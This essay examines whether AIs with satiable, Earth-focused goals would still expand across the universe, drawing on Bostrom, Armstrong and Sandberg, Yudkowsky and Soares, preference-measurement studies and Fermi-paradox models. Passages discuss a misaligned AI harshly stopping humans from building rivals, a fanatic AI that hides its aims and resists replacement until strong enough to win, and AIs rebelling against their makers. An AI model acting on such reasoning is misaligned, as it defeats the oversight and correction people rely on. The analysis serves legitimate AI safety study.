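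Eighteen rounds of tests on 32 paperclips also wouldn't require a galaxy's resources. When errors are independent, repeated tests reduce doubt so quickly that a small laboratory could remove nearly all of it. But if the AI's memory is corrupt, or it has misunderstood what a paperclip is, even a trillion tests may all give the same wrong answer. More resources help with such errors only if they let the AI check in a new way.

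An AI has a stronger reason to take more resources if its goal is about people than if it is counting paperclips. If it wants eight billion people to live as well as possible, up to some limit, it has to work out what would be good for each of them, and Bostrom notes that it could use extra computers to find better ways of using the resources it has at home. But it could increase its energy supply enormously without leaving the solar system by using the sunlight that misses Earth, which is nearly all of it.

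### Guarding something for ever

An AI that wants to protect Earth, or a group of people who live there, has to consider possible threats. The nearest come from humans, who might build a second AI with different goals. The first AI would have a reason to prevent this, perhaps by very harsh means. Aliens might also exist farther away. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time will want to gather matter from across the universe in case aliens arrive millions of years from now.

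*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how this could lead to a race. Several civilisations might each be happy for the universe to stay empty. But each worries that another will take the empty galaxies and use them against it, and knows that the others have the same worry. Each therefore concludes that it is safest to get there first, even if its probes then do nothing but keep watch.

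The argument is strongest if the AI's rivals are about as powerful as it is and start at about the same time. If a rival already holds ten thousand galaxies, an AI that starts now may never catch up, and it might be safer staying small and quiet. If there are no rivals, the defences are useless. The AI wouldn't know which case it was in, so it would have to weigh them all. Bostrom admits that we don't yet fully understand how a superintelligence should act if it is unsure whether others exist.

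Armstrong and Sandberg give several other reasons for expansion, but some of them require many groups with different aims. One group might love exploration, for example. Another might flee its rulers at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could ever catch it, and the rulers might send "police probes" ahead to prevent this. An AI with complete control of its planet could more easily prevent it by stopping anyone from launching.

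They also point out that a nearby supernova or a gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a distant explosion, could destroy a civilisation living around only a few stars. Colonies elsewhere would help an AI whose goal is to keep humanity from dying out, since they could carry on if Earth were destroyed. They would do much less for an AI that wants to protect Earth itself or eight billion specific people. Unless copies count, neither can be in two places at once, so protecting them where they are would matter more to the AI than building colonies.

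The Sun is a more predictable problem. It gets about ten per cent brighter every billion years, which will eventually make Earth too hot for life. In roughly five billion years it will swell into a red giant. An AI could put up a sunshade or slowly move Earth outwards, but after the Sun dies the AI would need another source of energy.

The AI might find a replacement for sunlight fairly close to Earth, in Jupiter's hydrogen. Jupiter contains about 1.4 × 10²⁷ kilograms of it, and fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6 × 10¹⁴ joules. That is roughly enough energy to replace the sunlight Earth now absorbs for 2 × 10¹⁷ years, more than ten million times the age of the universe. Nobody knows how to build a reactor that runs on ordinary hydrogen, but even Jupiter's deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that fuses more easily, would last for several trillion years.

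An AI that had to protect people for a trillion years could probably do it with the solar system's resources. If it had to protect them for as long as possible, with every further year counting as much as the last, each new star would add more years and no finite supply would be enough. "Keep these people safe" seemed satiable at the start because it names a fixed group, but whether it is satiable also depends on whether it has an end date.

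### How much would it cost to leave?

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation that could build machines that copy themselves would need remarkably few resources for space travel. If space travel instead took a great deal of resources, small gains in certainty or safety wouldn't justify it.

Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into more solar collectors, which provide energy to dig faster. Because the growth is exponential, they calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of it disappearing in the last four. The collectors would then surround the Sun. (An AI that cared about people would have to leave a gap so that Earth didn't go dark.)

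The energy would launch probes toward other galaxies. Each probe carries a "replicator" that can land on an asteroid and build whatever it needs, including more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator weighs 30 grams, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. As an upper limit, they use an older design that weighs 500 tonnes. Most of a probe's mass is fuel for slowing down when it arrives.

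| Rocket used for slowing down | Mass with a 30 g replicator | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30 g replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

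The launch times are how long the collectors would need to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Each galaxy would get two probes at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where dust is more dangerous. The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for the fusion rockets.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest part of the design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, probes would have difficulty getting beyond our small group of galaxies. But an AI that only wanted some insurance wouldn't need to reach a billion galaxies. As Bostrom points out, one successful self-copying probe is enough to start with, because it can make the rest. At the rocket efficiency the paper assumes, launching a single fusion probe would take about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in four hours.

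Bostrom argues that an impatient AI, one that cares less about the future the further away it is, might still expand to distant stars, because it would also care less about the resources it uses in the future. The AI today would care little about what a probe launched a hundred million years from now would bring in, but it would also care little about the resources used to launch it.

These figures are good evidence that the energy needed to leave wouldn't keep an AI on Earth. But leaving may have other drawbacks, and one of them may be much harder to reduce.

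### Probes that turn into rivals

An AI that sends out self-copying machines has to trust them. If it sends a probe to a galaxy a hundred million light years away and something goes wrong there, it won't find out for at least a hundred million years, and its reply will take at least as long again. A speaker on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, likewise says that people all live on or near one planet now, but our descendants will eventually be too spread out to coordinate.

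A probe's goals could change because of a copying error, or because it learned something new and interpreted its instructions differently. If its goal was to protect "my planet", it might start protecting the planet it had landed on. A probe whose goals had changed would control a star and could copy itself as easily as the original could, so the AI would have created the kind of rival it was trying to guard against.

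Bostrom lists a related reason for restraint. A power that rules unopposed but isn't sure it will stay united might avoid developing technologies that would make a break-up more likely or more dangerous.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan partly addresses the risk of goal drift. Their probes fly straight to their destinations instead of hopping from star to star, so two or three generations of probes could reach every available star. Goals have few chances to drift over so few generations, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect the project to be easier to control from the centre. An AI could also store its goals with error-correcting codes and have its probes compare copies. This should make drift rare, but even rare failures would matter with so many probes, since the fusion plan alone launches 1.5 billion.

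A simple formula shows how these considerations might balance. Suppose the chance that the AI's goal eventually fails is

*f*(*R*) = *f*₀ exp(−*R*/*R*₀) + *cR*

*R* is the number of other star systems the AI takes over, and *f*₀ is the chance of failure if it takes none. *R*₀ measures how quickly extra systems help, and taking *R*₀ of them cuts the original danger to about 37 per cent of what it was. *c* is the danger each system adds, for instance because its probes might become rivals.

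One more system removes (*f*₀/*R*₀) exp(−*R*/*R*₀) of the original danger and adds *c*. The AI should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

*R* = *R*₀ ln(*f*₀/(*cR*₀))

if *f*₀ is greater than *cR*₀. Otherwise even the first system brings more danger than it removes, and the AI should stay at home.

Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of failure at home is one per cent and *R*₀ is 10 systems. If each system adds a one-in-a-million risk, the AI should take 69 systems, which cuts the total risk from one per cent to about 0.008 per cent. If each system adds a 0.2 per cent risk, the AI should take none.

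Whether the AI would still leave depends heavily on how quickly extra systems reduce the original danger. The last column of the table replaces *f*₀ exp(−*R*/*R*₀) with *f*₀/(1 + *R*/*R*₀), which falls much more slowly as *R* grows.

| Danger added by each system | Best number of systems, fast decline | Best number of systems, slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 23 | 22 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 69 | 306 |
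| 10⁻⁹ | 138 | 9,990 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 345 | about 300 million |

Making the probes a trillion times more reliable increases the best number of systems only from 69 to 345 if the decline is fast, but from a few hundred to hundreds of millions if it is slow.

The danger might not grow steadily with the number of probes. One faulty probe that can copy itself could be as bad as a thousand, so most of the danger may come with the first launch. In that case, the AI would either stay home or go nearly everywhere, because once it had accepted the risk of the first launch, it would have little reason to stop.

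A goal about Earth doesn't guarantee that an AI would stay there, but the arguments from certainty and defence don't prove that it would take the whole universe. It might take nothing, or a modest buffer of nearby stars, which might or might not be visible from far away.

### Do most goals favour taking more?

Some philosophers doubt that powerful AIs would generally seek resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that people often conflate whether resources would be useful to an AI with whether it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work.

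He gives the example of an AI, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to build better technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

Gallow also asks what an AI would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as a random draw from all possible desires. The value the AI places on each complete way the world could turn out is drawn independently of the others. If the AI has only two options, say staying and leaving, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. When it has more options, Gallow finds that it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

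It is hard to say what Gallow's three biases imply about leaving home. Sending out probes might give an AI more choices later, but it might also leave more to chance. Gallow also stresses that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Gallow's results conflict less with those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares than they seem to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent is indifferent to some regions, so any use for their resources is enough to make it take them. Gallow's randomly chosen AI is hardly ever indifferent to anything. It may like or dislike leaving the stars untouched, and these preferences cancel out on average. An AI whose goal is only about Earth is much closer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent, but even a slight dislike of disturbing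 other stars could be enough to make it leave them alone.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticises the theorems more directly. He finds it plausible but unsurprising that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to his own lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He thinks an argument is still needed for the claim that AIs with a wide variety of goals, including those that care about people, would permanently disempower humanity.

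Thorstad also objects that such models make the AI a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but with preferences as simple as a count of 1s. People have many goals. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI might also have many goals, and its designers could help by making it averse to risk, putting a ceiling on its values or forbidding certain acts.

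One of Thorstad's objections is particularly relevant to an AI that values Earth. The model lets the agent give each region any weight, and he says the designers could give the human region a large one. The theorems would then predict that the AI moves resources into that region from places it values less, which he says isn't obviously bad.

He may be right that this would be good for people, but he is also describing an AI that leaves Earth. Thorstad disputes the claim that AIs would take power from humans. His criticism gives little reason to think that an AI devoted to humans would leave other stars alone, since it could look after its makers very well while bringing them energy from half the galaxy.

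### AIs that settle for good enough

Almost everything so far has been about maximisers, which always take the best option they can find. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an alternative, the satisficer, which goes back to Herbert Simon in 1956. It accepts any plan whose expected value is above some threshold. If the threshold for the paperclip-maker is a 99.9 per cent chance of having 32 good paperclips, it can make them, check them a few times and stop.

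But many other plans also pass the threshold. Making 32 paperclips and then taking over the galaxy to guard them gives at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The rule does not favour the modest plan, so what the AI does depends on which plan it happens to find first.

One plan a satisficer might easily find is to build a maximiser. Suppose the satisficer has to keep eight billion people safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Working out a detailed plan could be very difficult, and it might be much easier to write a program that makes people as safe as possible and put it in charge. That would meet the satisficer's goal, but no level of safety would be enough to meet the new program's goal, and it would have the same reasons to expand as any other maximiser. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call building a powerful agent of this kind a "surefire way to satisfice".

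Designers could try to rule this out by making the AI prefer plans that use fewer resources. In the bit universe, subtracting a hundredth of a point for each unit of energy taken from space would give the agent 7.97 points for taking three units and 7 for taking a hundred. The two plans would no longer tie, and the agent would prefer to take three. This works only if the AI also counts the resources used by everything it builds, and it may be hard to define what still counts as the AI's own action a thousand years after it wrote a program.

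Jessica Taylor proposed another design, the quantilizer. It starts with a list of possible actions and the probability that, say, a person would choose each one. It ranks the actions by how well they would serve its goal, keeps the best ones up to a total probability of one per cent, and picks from them at random. No action can be more than a hundred times as likely as it was on the original list.

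If a person would launch a self-copying probe in one decision out of a billion, the quantilizer would do so in at most one out of ten million. This limit is a safeguard for a single decision, but an AI that made ten million such decisions could have up to a 63 per cent chance of launching at least one probe, and one might be enough to spread beyond Earth. Quantilizers are also less capable, because they can't reliably choose a brilliant plan that a person would almost never think of.

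A deadline limits how far away anything useful can be. Suppose an AI cares only about what happens to people in the next hundred years. If its probes travel at half the speed of light and have to bring material back at the same speed, they can't go further than 25 light years and return in time, so most of the galaxy is useless to the AI. A rival a thousand light years away can't arrive in time to matter, so the AI doesn't need defences against it.

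Even if the goal has a deadline of a hundred years, the AI might afterwards want to make sure that everyone had been safe. It normally couldn't change what had happened, but a maximiser might spend a galaxy's worth of energy looking for physics that would let it influence the past. A designer could avoid this by having the AI shut down at the deadline.

What the AI had left running would then matter. An AI that doesn't care what happens after a hundred years has no reason to recall a probe it launched in year fifty, or to give the probe a deadline.

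## Which kind of goal is a trained AI likely to have?

The AIs considered so far have had goals that fit in one line. In practice, developers train a neural network on a vast amount of text, then reward it for doing well at tasks, without choosing exactly what goals it ends up with. The resulting AI may have a jumble of wants, as a person does, rather than a single goal. This raises the question of whether the jumble as a whole is satiable if most of the wants in it are.

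### One want that never runs out

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a trained AI is unlikely to have only satiable goals. A diver whose air fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe don't stockpile oxygen. The same people may keep wanting to improve the world for as long as they see easy ways to do it, so their wants as a whole are insatiable even though their want for oxygen is satiable. Likewise, an AI might get nearly everything it wants from one nuclear power station and still have a use for the rest of the universe because one of its wants is insatiable.

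The argument fits in a short formula:

*U* = *S* + *eA*

*U* is the value the AI gives to an outcome. *S* is the satiable part, such as the safety of everyone now on Earth, and it rises from 0 to a maximum of 1. *A* is the insatiable part, here the number of stars the AI has studied up close, an example chosen because curiosity sounds harmless. The weight *e* is positive but tiny.

The earlier goal that added a millionth of the total goal to the capped goal has this form. If two plans both leave *S* at 1, their values differ only by *e* times the difference in *A*. So *A* alone determines what happens to everything left over, however small *e* is.

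Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with how people treat chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees and hardly anyone hates them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and timber. Those two wants compete for the same forest. The leftover want would not have to compete with *S* for distant stars, because they are of no use for *S*.

They add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one of them is hard to satisfy. If an AI had a hundred wants, each with a two per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be 87 per cent. This assumes the wants are independent, which they might not be, since the same training produced all of them.

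Even when *e* is tiny, the leftover want can outweigh *S*. If the AI can reach 10²⁰ stars and *e* is a billionth, *eA* could grow to 10¹¹, while *S* can never exceed 1. That AI would give up everyone on Earth for a slightly better chance at the stars. If *A* were also capped at 1, all the stars together would be worth only a billionth to the AI, and it would leave only if the risk to *S* from leaving were less than about one in a billion.

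### When the leftover want loses

Studying the stars might have a cost that the AI also minds. Suppose it dislikes disturbing them, and *D* is the number it has disturbed:

*U* = *S* + *eA* − *dD*

If the AI can't study a star without disturbing it, each star adds *e* − *d*, and the AI stays home whenever *d* is larger than *e*. Because *S* is already full, this comparison decides what the AI does even if both weights are tiny. A one-time drawback, such as the effort of building the first probe, is less of an obstacle because the gains from enough stars could outweigh it.

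The same calculation applies to an AI that wants nature left untouched, though it might also leave Earth to stop anyone else from disturbing the stars.

Opposing wants also weaken the argument from large numbers of wants. If an AI with a hundred wants is likely to have one that favours expansion, it may also be likely to have one that opposes it. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that matter and energy help with most wants, while few wants require leaving them alone. That seems right for wants picked at random, but a company that trains an AI not to overreach is trying to give it a want that opposes expansion.

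The argument also assumes that the AI adds up its wants. If it cared about balance, its formula might be *U* = min(*S*, *A*), the smaller of the two, and more stars would add nothing once *A* reached 1. If it put *S* strictly first, it would use *A* only to choose between plans that were equally good for *S*. Almost any two plans differ slightly in how safe they leave Earth, so *A* would hardly ever matter.

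A trained AI might also not follow a formula at all. Different situations could bring out different wants, just as hunger affects what people do before lunch much more than after it. A want for more stars might have no effect until something triggered it. A satisficer doesn't maximise the sum either, although, as we saw, it might build a machine that does.

### Would laziness last?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such restraint would survive in a very capable AI, and make their fullest case in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the same site. They suggest that people who claim to have no great ambitions might still wipe out malaria if a trustworthy genie made it easy. A very clever AI would find many enormous projects easy, so it could change a great deal without trying hard.

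They accept that developers could train a language model to talk and act like somebody easily satisfied, but predict that this change would be superficial and would wear off as developers pushed the AI until it could cure cancer. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way to plan than "push a little, but not too hard, and build nothing that pushes harder". They call the argument about adding wants a simplification of this deeper one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter answer, adds that a lazy AI wouldn't object to curing its own laziness if that were easy. They also expect companies not to try, because lazy AIs would make less money.

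This prediction is based on a reading of past research, without a proof. It also seems to count more strongly against an AI being lazy than against it having satiable goals. A lazy AI holds back effort, whereas an AI with a satiable goal can work as hard as possible until it has nothing left to gain. A rule like "count each person's welfare up to 100" is also hardly more complicated than "count each person's welfare". An AI with a satiable goal would also have a reason not to hand over to a successor with different goals, if that successor might harm the people the AI looks after.

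The opposing case is that training weeds out fanatics, meaning AIs that would do anything to increase one number. Training makes many small changes to a network and keeps those that improve its score, so it tends to find methods that work well enough, not necessarily the best possible ones. A fanatic wastes effort on plots that its work doesn't require. If its developers plan to replace it with a version that has a different goal, it has to resist, and while it is still weak, they will catch it and delete it. An AI with less extreme goals would let them replace it. Over many rounds, developers would keep the AIs that don't plot or resist.

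That argument holds only if AIs improve slowly enough for developers to catch the dangerous ones and taking over the world is hard. It also requires fanatics to be bad at hiding, but a patient one might behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only some of the AIs that would expand. Developers can punish an AI for seizing a data centre, but they can't give it a galaxy during training to see what it does, so a mild want that would use a galaxy's resources may never lead to behaviour they would punish. A mild want of this kind is enough for the mixture argument, provided the AI weighs its wants consistently against each other. Training by trial and error may not produce such an AI.

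### What happens when researchers ask

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and made them choose one from each pair. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

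They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, and looked for the numbers that best predicted the choices by this rule:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted the rule better. The largest preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than one per cent of the sets of three outcomes tested. When they could answer freely instead of picking A or B, they named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that larger models behave more like maximisers, though the fitted utilities leave many answers unexplained.

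For lives and wellbeing, the researchers also varied the number at stake. They fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, or the amount of wellbeing, and *a* and *b* are constants for each group or individual. Every tenfold increase adds the same amount, so going from one life to ten is worth as much as going from eight billion to eighty billion. The curve gets flatter and flatter, but it has no ceiling.

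It is therefore neither satiable nor bounded. Each additional life raises the value, as with an aggregative goal, but by a shrinking amount, about *a*/*N* for the *N*th life. An AI that valued the number of people alive according to this curve would still take another star if it could fill it with people without giving anything up.

It would be much more careful about gambling, though. If it could either keep eight billion people or bet them on getting Bostrom's 10⁵⁸, with a single survivor if it lost, the logarithmic curve would lead it to bet only if its chance of winning were above 17 per cent. An AI that counted every life equally would bet at almost any odds.

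Mazeika and colleagues say that the logarithmic curve often fits very well, but they left out of their comparison any group or individual it fitted badly. A good fit over small numbers also can't show what happens at large ones. The table sets a logarithmic curve beside 1/(1 + (30/*N*)^0.1), a curve made up for this comparison that can never go above 1.

| Lives | Logarithmic curve | Curve with a ceiling |
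|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| 10 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| 100 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| 1,000 | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.874 |
| 10⁵⁸ | 3.722 | 1.000 |

Noisy questions about a thousand lives or fewer could not distinguish a logarithmic curve from a satiable one that follows the logarithm up to a million lives and then goes flat.

Questions about saving lives also concern people who already exist, so the answers can't show whether a model wants to create anybody.

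Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. Larger models' choices fit a hyperbolic curve better, on which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly as the delay grows. If a reward loses half its value in five years on such a curve, it still has about 1/2,000 of its value after ten thousand years. At a constant rate of loss, it would have almost none. So an AI that discounted rewards this way might still care a little about distant stars, if a pattern found over five years holds for ten thousand.

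They also found, in work they call preliminary, that models lean moderately towards outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiply. If the finding held up, the goal of having more copies of itself would be an obvious candidate for the *A* in an AI's formula.

### Do the answers hold up?

Later work supports the flattening. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Qwen3.5 9B, a small Alibaba model, has a score of 2.27 for saving two humans and 2.91 for saving sixty, an increase of only 0.64 for thirty times as many people. But the paper is mainly about a gap between the preferences models state and the way they behave, which casts doubt on how much such scores mean.

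*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports results that look closer to satiable goals. Ten models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between 20 pence and 12 pounds. When they rated the sums one at a time, every model's ratings flattened much faster than the usual human curve, and even small sums often got nearly the strongest rating. But a rating scale can't capture differences beyond its maximum, and models might not choose between prizes in the way their ratings suggest.

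A model's preferences also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) challenges the idea that a model has one stable set of utilities, and shows that deployment context changes how a model ranks countries. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and treats a model as more like a population than a person, with a spread of preferences that changes with the situation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that how consistent a model seems depends strongly on how researchers question it.

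A model that wants one thing as a customer-service assistant and another as a coding agent may have no single *U* to which the mixture argument applies. But the results of Mazeika and colleagues suggest that these differences may shrink as models improve.

Stated preferences in present models are very weak evidence of what a far more capable AI would do with a galaxy. The models chose between short descriptions and gained or lost nothing by their choices. A far more capable AI would also need further training, perhaps by quite different methods, which could change what it wants. The measurements are a reason to doubt that trained AIs will count every life equally, but not a reason to expect a point at which more lives stop counting.

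### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

Developers might do better to look for satiable wants one at a time. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts from the idea that some unintended wants would take almost nothing to satisfy. For instance, an AI might want a high score from a grader, which developers can give it for free.

The post also proposes a way to measure when such a want is nearly satisfied. Developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it wants most, and they adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI has no preference between the two. If getting nothing is worth zero to the AI, the guaranteed reward is then worth 99 per cent as much to it as that cheap thing.

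This only compares things that take few resources to provide. An AI with *U* = *S* + *eA* could seem almost perfectly satisfied as long as nobody offered it stars. Redwood Research discusses a similar case, an AI whose wants are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the easy wants are satisfied, the ambitious ones determine nearly everything it does, although it would still want to avoid losing what it has. The post also does not present the method as a lasting solution for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

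### AIs that don't like to gamble

Another approach is to shape how an AI values resources in general. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs towards the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−0.01*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI like this would rather have a 51 per cent chance of about 394 dollars than a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe. If it turned out to be misaligned, people could pay it a small wage not to rebel, as long as it thought they were more likely to pay than its rebellion was to succeed.

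The formula has the same shape as 1 − exp(−*N*), so it is bounded but not satiable. Forethought accepts that such an AI still prefers more resources to fewer, and notes that the formula describes which gambles the AI would take, not how hard it would work for another dollar. The AI would still take a star if it could do so without risk or giving anything up. The plan also stops working for an AI that is almost certain a rebellion would succeed, and the misaligned AIs in the visibility objection face no opposition.

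Rounding could accidentally turn this bounded goal into a satiable one. If a computer stored *u* as an ordinary 64-bit number, *u* would round to exactly 1 for every fortune above roughly 3,750 dollars. But a neural network doesn't have to store its preferences in that form, and an AI that cared about the difference could calculate *u* more precisely.

Forethought's defence of the formula also bears on the dispute about laziness. An AI that follows the formula makes choices that seem absurd to us, but they are consistent, and nobody could exploit them by leading it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Forethought therefore sees little reason for the AI to abandon those choices on reflection. The same should hold for an AI that maximises a satiable goal, so a limit on what an AI wants may be more stable than a limit on how hard it tries.

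In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this attitude in four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They wrote descriptions of a character who values each additional dollar or computer much less than the one before. One copy of each model received the description in its prompt, and they trained another copy to respond the same way without it.

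In one test question, the model has 70,000 dollars and must choose between two bets. The first offers an 86 per cent chance of winning 28,000 dollars, and the second offers a 78 per cent chance of winning 890,000. If the model loses either bet, it loses everything. The second bet pays nearly fifty times as much on average, but the formula ranks the first higher because it is less likely to lose.

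The training made models noticeably more cautious, and it worked best on two models from Google's Gemma family. The caution partly carried over to questions about computing time and, more weakly, to questions about saving lives. But the largest model was too cautious every time in a test with gambles close to the point of indifference. The training also unintentionally made all four models keener on quick rewards.

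Dhoot and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about seeking wealth, and the answers were close to those from before the training. By that measure, the models had become more risk-averse but did not seek less wealth.

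## Could stay-at-home goals explain why we see no alien machines?

Stay-at-home goals could explain why we see no alien machines only if practically every AI had them. One AI that stayed home would explain only why we see no machines from its own planet. Other planets may have produced powerful AIs too, and a single AI that spread could have filled the galaxy by now.

### One exception is enough

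Suppose *n* civilisations have each built a powerful misaligned AI, near enough and early enough that we would see the results if it had spread. Let *s* be the chance that each AI stays at home. If the AIs act independently, the chance that they all stay at home is *s*ⁿ.

With *s* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, the chance of silence is about one in 38,000. For an even chance of silence, *s* would have to be about 0.993, meaning that only one AI in 145 ever left.

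| Number of AIs | Chance that all stay home if *s* = 0.9 | *s* needed for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.9993 |
| 1,000,000 | below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.9999993 |

An AI that stays put for a billion years and then leaves also counts as an exception. If the hundred AIs are five billion years old, an *s* of 0.993 allows each only about a 0.14 per cent chance of leaving in any billion years. Each AI must also keep its makers, and any species that evolves after them, from leaving.

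The physicist S. Jay Olson doubts that good intentions could keep the exceptions so rare. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), he argues that even if most advanced aliens were monks who had given up all worldly gain, some would build a superintelligence carelessly, and such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. He relies on the claim that AIs in general seek resources, which is too strong for AIs with satiable goals, but his argument requires only an occasional accident.

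Olson also expects machines that can fill a galaxy to spread to others, so *n* should include AIs in other galaxies, which could make it very large. However, distant expanders would be as hard to detect before they arrived as the fast probes discussed at LessWrong. In Olson's model, an AI that expands at 90 per cent of the speed of light has covered nine tenths of the distance to us by the time the first light from its expansion reaches us.

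Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) reviews later work by Hanson and colleagues, who took up Olson's approach. They call civilisations that expand visibly "loud" and the rest "quiet", and their conclusion about quiet ones is the title of both their paper and the review. The formula above gives a similar result. If *s* is 0.9, there are about nine quiet AIs for every loud one, and with 29 or more AIs in total, the chance of seeing no loud ones is below five per cent. Unless *s* is extremely close to 1, seeing no loud AIs suggests that there are few AIs of either kind.

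### AIs that are alike for the same reason

So far we have treated the AIs' goals as independent of one another. But if something about building an AI always leads to a satiable goal, AIs on every planet would have satiable goals.

Suppose we consider two theories equally likely. In the first, some common cause makes every AI stay at home, so *s* = 1. In the second, there is no such cause and *s* = 0.9. The chance that a hundred AIs all stay at home is then the average of 1 and 0.00003, or just over 50 per cent. The average value of *s* is 0.95, but a hundred independent AIs that each had an *s* of 0.95 would all stay at home only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

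This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The curve *s*ⁿ bends upwards, and for any such curve, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. So if all the AIs share the same *s* and we aren't sure what it is, our uncertainty makes silence more likely. Someone who thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely would give a hundred AIs a 1 in 101 chance of all staying at home. Someone who was sure that *s* was 1/2 would put the chance at about 1 in 10³⁰.

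The economist Ben Golub, the researcher Gavin Leech, Hanson and Anders Sandberg discussed the question on the social network X in June 2026. One reply was that varying probabilities make silence less likely. This is true if the probabilities are known and differ between AIs. If fifty AIs have an *s* of 1 and fifty have an *s* of 0.9, the chance that they all stay at home is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.52 per cent, slightly less than the 0.59 per cent for a hundred AIs at 0.95. If instead all the AIs share one probability and we are unsure what it is, our uncertainty makes silence more likely, and the effect is far larger.

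A shared cause would still have to make each AI almost certain to stay at home. If it raised *s* only to 0.99, the chance that all the AIs stayed at home would be 37 per cent for a hundred AIs, but only 0.004 per cent for a thousand.

### What might AIs on different planets share?

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) proposes that old societies and their AIs might be cooperative and benefit less and less from extra resources. Evolution rewards cooperation, and Vallstrom argues that it would do so among AIs too. An AI that cared about others and had little to gain from more stars would need a good reason to remake a galaxy.

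Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if the benefit grows more slowly than any root of the resources, such as the square root or the hundredth root. A logarithm meets this test. Studies have found that life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and that many rich countries are past the point where using more resources adds much to wellbeing.

Backups have diminishing returns as well. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9, three attempts give a 99.9 per cent chance, and a fourth adds only 0.09 percentage points. So an AI that wanted other stars only as backups might need just a few.

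But a logarithm has no upper limit, so diminishing returns alone wouldn't keep a maximiser at home. Leaving would also need a downside that the AI cared about. Vallstrom's appeal to cooperation might supply one, since a considerate AI would mind disturbing others. That appeal is less convincing for a misaligned AI that has already defeated everyone on its planet and has nobody left to cooperate with. The evidence about income also tells us little about an AI with an aggregative goal, which can create more people instead of enriching existing ones.

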